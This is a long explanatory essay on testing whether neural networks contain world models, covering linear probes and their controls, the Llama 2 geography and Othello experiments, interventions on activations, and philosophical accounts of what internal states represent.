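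No linear function of the input can find that remainder, and strings of two moves are enough to prove it. RR and LL both lead to C, while RL and LR both lead back to A. A linear function scores each string by adding one weight for its first move and one for its second. The scores of RR and LL together use each of the four weights once, as do the scores of RL and LR, so the two totals are equal. They would differ if strings leading to C always scored above some threshold and strings leading to A always scored below it. So a linear probe that tells A from C in the activations has found something the network computed.

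The correct output gives the end marker a positive probability in room A and zero probability in the other rooms. "The walker is in A" therefore fails the emergent condition, because the output already reveals whether it is true. The room number passes, because the correct output is the same in B, C and D and so can't distinguish them.

### Choosing the probe and the baselines

The first decision in a real test is which property to look for, and the four rooms show how much depends on it. Next comes the class of probe. The usual choice for a numerical property is ridge regression, a linear method. If the rows of a matrix *A* hold the activations for each example and *Y* holds the true values of the property (not the network's output), it chooses the weights *W* (not the world) that minimise

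‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights, which would let the probe fit chance patterns in its training examples. Researchers then test the probe on examples it has not seen and usually report *R*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a constant guess scores about 0, and a probe that does worse than a constant guess scores below 0.

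More flexible probes often score slightly higher, but they can also memorise more. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation with ELMo, a language model whose activations seemed to encode each word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

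A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave higher accuracy than the second, 97.2 percent against 96.6, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

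*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for that task memorises each word's tag, so the control may reveal little about how a probe handles a property that depends on context.

The objection is even more serious for latent states. The token L appears in every room of the ring, so giving each token a fixed random label would make a poor control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a better one for networks that track a state. It pairs one string with the whole sequence of correct states from another, then trains a probe on the mismatched pairs. In one task, the network tracked whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd, which amounts to a ring of two rooms. Probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97 percent,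 and the controls scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent.

Shuffling whole sequences also gives the correct chance level. In the ring of four rooms, the walker is always in A or C after an even number of moves and in B or D after an odd number. A probe that uses only the number of moves in the string is therefore right half the time, compared with 25 percent for a blind guess among the four rooms. A score of 50 percent is thus no evidence that the network tracks the room.

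Two further baselines are a probe on an untrained network of the same design, which shows how much comes from the architecture alone, and a probe on the input, which tests whether the world model is learned. The result also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports probes for the physical state in the activations of LeWorldModel, a JEPA, on a task with a cube. *R*² was 0.27 with 1 percent of the available training examples and 0.74 with all of them. Reporting only one of these figures could make the same network seem to encode almost none of the state or a fair amount of it.

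The last step is to decide, before looking at the results, what accuracy would count as success. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) registered his criterion in advance for an experiment on whether a language model represents the routes it decides not to take. The probe's paired accuracy was 2.0 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. The probe failed, but even a much higher score would have been hard to interpret, because anyone who knows which route the model chose can sometimes identify the unchosen one by elimination. Sion also warns that a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because another probe or another layer might reveal it.

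### A map of the world in Llama 2

The best-known application to real geography is by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They passed the names of 39,585 places through the Llama 2 language models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained ridge regression probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same with the names of 37,539 historical figures to predict the year each died. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, *R*² was 0.91 for the places and 0.84 for the years. Probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better. For places within New York City, *R*² was only 0.36.

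Gurnee and Tegmark called these representations "basic ingredients" of a world model, not a complete one, and they raised the main objection themselves. If the network recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's average coordinates during its own training, and the result would look like a map even though the geography came from the probe. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probes. For each place, they measured the fraction of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, which would be 0.5 at random. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong place. They considered this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which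 the probe has to translate into ours.

Li and colleagues replied that more work would be needed to show that the map is learned, because counts of which words appear together already contain geographic information. Barenholtz (2026) did some of that work in *World Properties without World Models* by running the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. He also probed Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so places that share a name get different vectors. The table compares both kinds of vector with two language models on the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

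| What the probe receives | *R*², latitude / longitude | Median error | *R*², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One vector per place or person (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Fixed associations between words are therefore enough to match the smaller language model on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death. The larger model still places cities far more precisely, but Barenholtz found that most of its lead came from putting them in the right country. On a slightly larger set of places, a predictor that was given each place's true country and always guessed that country's average position reached an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A probe can therefore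 reach an *R*² of 0.9 even if the model encodes no location information finer than the country.

When he left out a whole continent, every representation did worse than guessing the average. With the Americas missing, the probe on Llama-2-7B misplaced the typical American place by 152 degrees of longitude. This test is harsh because the probe has to extrapolate far beyond its training examples, so even a model with its own coordinates could fail it. Another of his results favours the language model. After he removed everything that a linear function could predict from the country, a new probe could still partly order the places within each country. Its predicted latitudes had a correlation of 0.55 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

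Whether the map counts as learned depends on what one takes as the input. If the input is just the place name, the map counts as learned in Llama-2-7B, because a probe on the average of the name's input vectors scores only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, far below a probe on the later activations. If the input is the training text, much of the map was already in the word counts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how it got there. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and word vectors trained on such counts form a curved sheet that resembles a map. Barenholtz's baseline shows that decoding alone cannot distinguish a map from a well-organised set of word associations. It doesn't show that the models lack a map, since the counts record real distances, and he doesn't claim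 that it does.

### Probing systems built as world models

Even a transition model that engineers built on purpose might fail this test. Li and colleagues note that, by their definition, the kind of system Ha and Schmidhuber called a world model does not necessarily contain one. It takes pictures as input, and its activations might not make the state of the game easy to read.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested two such systems on the Atari game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion. The table gives the *R*² of linear probes at the best layer.

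| What the probe receives | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Activations of a random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Activations of IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Activations of DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Probes decode the paddle and the score almost perfectly from both systems, but also from the pixels, so neither property passes the learned condition. Only the ball's position passes, and the probes decode it least accurately. In IRIS, most of the ball information comes from the part that turns frames into tokens, which already reaches 0.83 for the horizontal position, and the transformer adds just 0.02. The pixel baseline is also weaker than it could be, because Zhang kept the ridge penalty at 1 throughout. A higher penalty would have pushed the probe towards a constant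 guess, with an *R*² near 0 instead of −1.31. Some of the gap between the pixels and the activations therefore reflects how the probe was tuned.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed three systems that learn to predict abstract states, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, on deliberately simple tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Errors were mostly between 0 and 7 percent for positions, and between 3 and 22 percent for velocities. Velocity is harder to decode because a single frame doesn't show it. When they cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three frames to one, the velocity error on the cart task rose to about 130 percent, worse than the shuffled control.

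They also showed that a perfect probe score doesn't guarantee good planning. When they gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions of the next state, probes still recovered the state with an *R*² of 1, while the planner's performance fell. To measure what the probes missed, they let each model predict several steps ahead without new observations, then compared the predicted internal state with the one the model inferred from the actual observations. On the cart task, TD-MPC2 with image inputs scored about 30 percent on this measure after ten steps (100 percent would be perfect agreement), although its controller could still solve the task.

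*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a similar result. In a two-room environment, probes decoded the physical state from LeWorldModel at least as well as from another model, PLDM, but LeWorldModel planned worse.

### When latent variables can be recovered at all

These experiments test whether a particular network has recovered the state, while research on identifiability examines whether the data determine the state in the first place. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) defines a world model in these terms. Latent variables *z* produce the observation *x* through an invertible function, and a network learns the world model if its representation *Φ* satisfies *Φ*(*x*) = *T*(*z*) for some simple transformation *T*, such as a linear one.

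Without further assumptions, a network trained only on pictures cannot be guaranteed to recover the variables that produced them. Suppose that a ball's position and the brightness of the room are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Their sum and difference, each multiplied by 1/√2 (about 0.71), are also independent and follow that bell curve. A world built from these two new quantities could produce exactly the same pictures, so the pictures cannot show which pair is real. The same problem arises with other distributions, because they can be converted to bell curves and back, and the alternatives can then be badly distorted versions of the real variables.

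Such mixtures matter less to a linear probe, because it can add and subtract the two quantities to get the originals back. Researchers therefore distinguish linear identifiability, where the representation is a linear mixture of the true variables, from recovering each variable separately. LeJEPA is a joint-embedding design that pushes its embeddings towards a bell-curve distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that LeJEPA achieves linear identifiability if and only if the latent variables follow bell curves. The room number doesn't follow one, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the four rooms.

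*DSReg* (2026) adds that no criterion based only on the distribution of the embeddings can separate the mixed variables. A researcher could therefore fail to find position in a single activation even though a linear probe would recover it. But *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a JEPA that takes actions into account can recover each variable separately, though in an arbitrary order and on a distorted scale.

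Training on many tasks may help too. Zhang, Chen and Chen assume that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and measure a function's complexity by how many binary inputs it must multiply together. They prove that, for any single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that first recovers the latent variables. With many tasks, the network can reuse the recovered variables, and recovering them is simpler overall once it reduces the total complexity of the tasks by more than *d*², where *d* is the number of binary latent variables. Two binary variables can number four rooms, so the reduction would have to be more than 4. This may be why a network trained to predict all kinds of text would recover more of the world than one trained to answer a single question.

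Even where the data determine the state, a trained model may not recover it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWorldModel the true state of the cart and pole, scrambled by an invertible function so that no information was lost. With one layer of scrambling, the error in decoding positions was about 0.5 percent and the system solved the task. With two layers, the error exceeded 1.5 percent and the system failed.

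## Checking whether the network uses the decoded state

A probe can decode the room from a network's activations even if that information has no effect on the network's predictions. Li and colleagues imagine activations with two parts, where one contains the world model and the later layers use only the other.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can decode information that could not have helped the network with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe still read the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. On a network of the same design trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses, a probe scored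 82.9 percent. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. For the same design trained on ordinary data, starting with random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests which decodable properties matter by removing them from BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides. The method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions the probe relies on from the activations, and repeats this until no new linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. The last step of the network then predicts words from what remains. Its accuracy was about 94 percent before any removal, because the input in this test included the word to be predicted.

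| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, broad classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

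A probe can find phrase starts, but removing that information doesn't hurt the network's predictions, so the last step of the network doesn't use it, though Elazar and colleagues point out that an earlier layer might. Part of speech does matter, because removing it lowers accuracy far more than removing random directions does. The last row shows why the random control is necessary. BERT has only 768 directions at this point, and removing almost any 738 of them ruins its predictions, so without the control the fall to 7.1 percent would wrongly look like the strongest result in the table.

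### Complete, partial and local models

Li and colleagues turn the idea of use into three formal conditions. Recall that *f*₂ is the part of the network that maps the activations *z* to the output, and *g* is the probe. A world model is causally complete if there is a function *φ*₂ such that

*f*₂(*z*) = *φ*₂(*g*(*z*))

The output then depends only on the decoded state. In the four rooms, a perfect predictor of the coin-tossing walker could meet this condition, because the walker's room determines the probability of each move.

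Now suppose the walker repeats its last move two times in three whenever it can. The room still fixes which moves are legal, but their probabilities also depend on the last move. Li and colleagues call a model causal if it fixes some aspect of the output, which a function *h* extracts:

*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *φ*₂(*g*(*z*))

Here *h* would turn the probabilities into a list of legal moves. The aspect has to vary between rooms. The network gives some move a positive probability in every room, so fixing that aspect would prove nothing.

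A world model is local if the condition holds only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who found that a language model fine-tuned on descriptions of actions in a small domain represented the situation those actions produced. There was no evidence that the representation mattered for text on other subjects. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local world models, and think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete one in ChatGPT.

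Observation alone can't establish any of these conditions. If a network stores the room twice and reads only the second copy, a probe on the first copy will satisfy both equations on every input, because the two copies always match. A researcher has to change one copy so that they differ, so Li and colleagues recommend testing the equations on activations that no input produces.

### Editing the room from B to C

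Suppose a probe computes the room number as 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ from two activations, and that after the move R these are 0.3 and 0.4. The probe's output is then 1.0, which means room B. The shortest change to the activations that raises the output to 2, room C, adds 0.4 to *z*₁ and 0.2 to *z*₂.

Before running the edited network, the researcher works out what it should predict if it uses the room. The next move alone can't distinguish B from C, because both moves are equally likely in each room. The probabilities of two-move sequences do differ between the rooms.

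| Room | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The edit should therefore make LL acceptable and RR unacceptable. The researcher feeds the edited network each pair of moves, multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the two moves, and compares the products with the row for C.

The control is an edit of the same length in another direction. Subtracting 0.2 from *z*₁ and adding 0.4 to *z*₂ leaves the probe's reading at 1.0, so the predictions should stay close to the row for B. In a network with hundreds of activations, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the probe's, so researchers can draw several control directions at random. If the control edits also make LL acceptable, the first edit may have worked only by disrupting the network.

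The type of network also matters, because a transformer can recompute the room from the original moves. It may therefore reject LL even though it uses the room for each prediction. An edit from C to D avoids this problem because it should remove R from the next prediction.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an early edit of this kind, made to a unit that tracks whether an Amazon review is favourable. The unit is one of 4,096 in a recurrent network trained on 82 million reviews. A threshold on this unit alone sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier that used every unit.

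They then held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The printed samples were mostly enthusiastic when the unit was at 1. At −1, every review contained something negative, but some also contained praise, such as "Great little item". They suggest this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

Li and colleagues use this as their example of an incomplete causal model, because sentiment influences the text without determining the next character. They describe values of zero and one and human labellers who judged the results, but the 2017 paper gives the values as −1 and 1 and prints samples with no scores and no comparison with other units. The samples are good evidence that the unit affects the tone of the text, but not of how much.

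### Editing an Othello board

The Othello experiments provide such measurements. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as A4, with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network on data without any games that opened at C5, which excluded a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

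The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 percent for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25.4 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry that such a probe might have computed the board itself.

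To change one disc, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations instead of the probe:

*x′* = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and *α* sets the size of each step. The update was applied at the latest move in the sequence, in the fourth layer and every layer after it. If the new board has *N* legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's top *N* predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Half of the 2,000 test boards could not arise in any legal game, so the network could not have seen them in training.

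Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that the same network encodes the board linearly. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes trained on black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no linear function can compute color from those two facts, just as none could find the remainder in the ring of rooms. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher looked for the wrong property.

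Using a linear probe, Nanda and colleagues made a simpler edit by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer.

| Edit | Errors if the network is left alone | Errors after the edit | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, nonlinear probe, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | 96% |
| Flip a disc, nonlinear probe, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | 98% |
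| Flip a disc, linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 | 96% |
| Erase a disc, linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Flip a disc in the second half of a game, linear direction | 1.99 | 0.11 | 94% |

Edits based on the first probe produced the right moves on unreachable boards, which should not have happened if the probe had computed the board by itself. The board therefore meets the causal condition for one aspect of the output, the set of legal moves. The score doesn't measure the probabilities of those moves, so it doesn't quite establish completeness.

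### Rules that run beside the board

Later studies found that the network also contains many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Lin and colleagues found in a single neuron in 2024. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

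Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically and found that short decision trees accurately describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern of discs that makes a square legal, and compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions with the pattern and 8 percent of the others. The neurons do act as the trees describe, but in most cases the network still predicted the move, so other mechanisms must contribute.

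Not all of these rules are evidence against the network using the board. A neuron that helps compute who owns B4 helps build the board, and a neuron that recognises a pattern of discs and promotes a move uses it. The model would be partial only if some route from the moves to the prediction bypassed the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of such a route. From about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. This became more common towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. The same trend appeared when they required only the squares that make the moves legal to be right, instead of the full board. But edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, as the table shows, so the network seems to use both routes.

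### How edits mislead

An edit can push the activations into a state the network never produces, and the network's behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. The risk grows with the size of the edit. *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies networks trained on several variants of the game, notes that editing every layer steers the predictions most strongly but may go too far. Copying activations from a real input reduces this risk. In the four rooms example, a researcher could replace the activations after RRL, which ends in room B, with those after RR, which ends in room C. But copying all the activations also copies whatever else differs between the two strings, such as the last move.

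*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses only target boards that pass a legality check and have different legal moves from the original board. If the legal moves were the same, an edit that did nothing could get a perfect score.

Later layers can also undo an edit. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues flipped a disc in one layer, the next layer flipped it back, and the change lasted only when they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive the edit, or that the network may correct for it. A failed edit at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the state. Editing every layer leaves less of the computation to the network, so success there is weaker evidence that the network uses the state than success with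 a single edit.

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the four rooms, L is certain only in D, so a direction that separates D from the other rooms may just make the network output L. Adding it would produce the right prediction even if the network kept no record of the room. The edit from B to C is less open to this explanation, because it should not change the network's predictions until the second move. The effect of flipping one Othello disc is also hard to explain this way, because the flip changes which moves are legal on other squares.

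Elazar and colleagues checked whether removing one property also removed others that go with it. They gave the network back the correct label for each word and retrained its last step. For broad parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9 to 97.3 percent, so the missing labels could account for the drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8 percent, which suggests that the procedure had also removed other information.

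### How large an effect should count

Li and colleagues set no threshold for a good approximation and say that what counts as good depends on the context. To judge an edit's effect, researchers can compare it with the effect of a control edit to see whether the original effect is specific to the state. They can also compare it with the full change that the edited state implies to see how much of the output depends on the state.

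Suppose that after the edit from B to C the network gives LL a probability of 0.20 and RR a probability of 0.05. LL started at 0 with a target of 0.25, and RR started at 0.25 with a target of 0, so the edit moved both predictions 80 percent of the way. If random edits move them 2 percent of the way, the network uses the room, though something else also affects its predictions. If random edits move them 70 percent, the result is little evidence that the network uses the room.

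An intervention can have a much larger effect than its control and still fall far short of the full change. Outside the centre of the board, Singh and colleagues' intervention pushed the target square below 1 percent of its original probability ten times as often as the control did, but in only 7.7 percent of cases. The Othello board edits removed 94 to 99 percent of the errors, which is strong evidence of use. The comparison was with an unedited network rather than with random edits, but a random edit would be unlikely to produce exactly the right new moves. A specific effect is enough to claim that a network "uses" a state, but claiming that the state explains the network's behaviour requires an effect close to the full change.

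### What causal abstraction adds

Editing a state and checking the next output tests only one link in a computation. Causal abstraction, which Sion describes as a formal language for linking interventions to claims about mechanisms, extends the test to a whole chain of links. The researcher writes down a simple step-by-step model, matches each step to some part of the network, and checks whether changing a step has the same consequences in the model and the network.

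For the four rooms, the simple model is the transition table, which gives the room after each move. The string RRLR leads through B, C and B to C. If the researcher changes the third room from B to C, the table implies that the last R leads to D, where only L is legal. The researcher then makes the matching edit to the network's activations at the third move, and the network should predict L after the fourth. A transformer that recomputes the room from all the moves at each step would fail this test, even if it responded correctly to every edit made at the latest move.

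The Othello edits were all made at the latest move, so they show that the represented board affects the prediction, but not that the network computes each board from the previous one. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move, up to 60, to update the board one move at a time. This network has eight layers, so it can't be doing that for a whole game.

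## Deciding whether a decoded and used state represents the world

Passing the decoding and intervention tests does not settle what a network's internal state represents. Suppose a network trained on the four rooms keeps a single number, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 for every R and goes down by 1 for every L. A probe reads the room from this number, and editing it changes the predicted moves as it should. Now suppose the same strings came from a lift in a building with four floors, with R written for up and L for down. Training on them would produce the same network. So the number could represent the room, the floor, or only a running count of the moves in the string.

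Philosophers have long asked the same question about brain states. Some base their answer on the structure these states share with the world, and others on the information the states carry and what they are for.

### Shared structure

Robert Cummins (1996), Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004), William Ramsey (2007), and Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) developed theories of the first kind, which are similar to Craik's small-scale model. In these theories, internal states can represent things partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski distinguish such states from detectors. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to smoke but has no parts whose relations mirror anything about the fire.

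Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives an exact definition. There is a structural correspondence between a relation *V* on internal states and a relation *H* on things in the world if some function *f* maps the states onto the things so that, for every pair of states,

*V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) ↔ *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ))

In the example, the states are the numbers 0 to 3, and *f* maps them to rooms A to D. *V* is "is one less than" and *H* is "is immediately to the left of". The number 0 is one less than 1, and A is immediately to the left of B. But 0 is not one less than 2, and A is not immediately to the left of C. For all 16 ordered pairs of numbers, *V* holds exactly when *H* holds for the corresponding rooms, although *V* is arithmetical and *H* is spatial.

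### Newman's problem

On its own, this condition is far too easy to meet. The mathematician Newman (1928) made this point against Bertrand Russell in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. Newman replied that if we know only that some relation gives those parts a certain structure, we know almost nothing about them, because any collection with the right number of things has some relation with that structure.

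Even an untrained network can satisfy the formula in the four-room example. We record its activations after any four strings, call the results *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and assign them to rooms A to D in that order. We then define *V* as the relation that holds between *p* and *q*, *q* and *r*, and *r* and *s*, and between no other pair. The formula now holds perfectly. It also holds if we relabel the states, because we can define a suitable *V* for each of the 24 ways of assigning them to rooms.

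Newman calls relations defined by listing pairs fictitious. He argues that insisting on real relations doesn't solve the problem, because real but trivial ones can produce the same structures. These are easy to find in a network. If we sort the four states by the value of one activation, "has the next higher value" is a real relation that puts them in a row. Four states can be ordered in 24 ways, so if activation values were random, about 67 of the 1,600 activations in a layer of the taxi network (1,600 / 24) would put the states in any order we chose.

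Using a simple probe and testing it on new strings removes much of this freedom. An activation that puts four states in order by chance will usually misplace a fifth. But testing on new strings can't show whether the states correspond to the rooms, the floors of the lift or the count of moves, since all three fit every string equally well.

### Making the correspondence do some work

Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) proposes that a correspondence can help to fix what a state represents only if the system uses it. In his 2018 book, Shea requires the system's processing to be systematically sensitive to the relation between its internal states. He also requires that the corresponding things in the world, and the relation between them, matter to the tasks the system performs, and that the correspondence directly explain how the system succeeds at those tasks.

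Shea's example of a useless correspondence is the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London. Under some mapping, their positions already matched the towns, rivers and mountains of India before the British surveyed the country. The survey was worth the effort because it produced maps on which distance on paper, which people can readily use, matched distance on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

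Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls matches "higher than". But the monkeys respond to each call separately and do not compare them, so Shea concludes that the calls do not represent height. A rat's place cells are different. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, and in several models of route planning the rat's brain uses this pattern to find a short way to food. Shea thinks that here the correspondence does explain the rat's success.

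The relation between *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* fails Shea's test because nothing later in the untrained network responds to it. The trained network's number can pass, and we can measure how much the network's success depends on the number matching the rooms. Suppose the network predicts only R when the number is below 0.5, and only L when it is 2.5 or more. A researcher then reduces the step for R from 1 to 0.9 but leaves the step for L at 1, so the number falls 0.1 further behind with each R. After RLRLRLRRR the walker is in D but the number is 2.4, so the network wrongly allows another R. The earliest possible error comes after nine moves, as here. With a step of 0.95 it comes after 19 moves, and with a step of 0.8 after three.

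This still doesn't settle whether the state represents rooms or floors, because the network would make the same errors on the lift's strings. On Shea's view, the answer depends on which of them explains why training produced this network, so two identical networks with different training histories could represent different things. Anyone who claims that a state represents streets therefore needs evidence about the training data as well as about the network.

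### Information and function

Informational theories start from the causes of a state instead of its relations to other states. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, which Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) summarise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state carries the information that something is the case if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is the case is 1. Other versions require only that the state make it more probable. Successful probes are evidence of such a probabilistic link.

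However, if a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a state in a frog's brain that flies usually cause but bees sometimes cause too. The state would represent "fly or bee", so the frog would make no mistake about the bee. Similarly, if a network's pattern for room C also appeared in room D after very long strings, the pattern would represent "C, or D after a long string", and we could not say that the network had lost track of the room.

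Teleosemantic theories solve this by holding that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that its history determines this function. Shea names three kinds of history that can do so: natural selection, the survival of an individual organism and learning from feedback. Frogs have kept the habit of snapping at small dark moving things because most of those things were food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

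In a trained network, learning from feedback is the obvious candidate, because training favours internal states that help reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the training of language models meets the teleosemantic requirement. Millière and Buckner add that some artificial systems may get their functions from their designers' intentions. That account would fit Dreamer's purpose-built transition model.

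Millière and Buckner describe a way to test, given a standard of correctness, whether a particular error comes from a false representation. Suppose the walker is in D, but the network gives R a probability of one half, and the probe reads C. If a researcher changes the state from C to D and the network then predicts only L, the network probably erred because it represented the walker as being in the wrong room. If the prediction doesn't change, the error probably has another cause. Such a test could distinguish a network that represents the map but has the wrong location from one that doesn't represent the map.

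Jacqueline Harding's 2023 criteria for language-processing networks combine these ideas. A component represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the component can misrepresent the property. She tests for use by checking whether an intervention makes performance worse, and she lets the researcher choose what counts as the task. This makes the criteria easy to apply, but the verdict can depend on the task chosen. For example, a model may represent capital cities if its task is to name them correctly, but only patterns among words if its task is to predict text.

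### What it would take for a language model

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, looks for a less arbitrary way to identify the task. He assumes for the sake of argument that a theory like Shea's is right, and asks whether a model that only reads and writes text could represent anything besides text. He concludes that it could, but that nobody has yet shown that one does.

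Williams gives two ways a model's activations could correspond to the world without representing it: the correspondence may be a coincidence, or a by-product of a correspondence with language. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the activations for colour words in three language models modestly matched a standard map of colour perception. But writers use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the match may reflect only how the words are used. Barenholtz's results with word vectors raise the same possibility for maps of the world.

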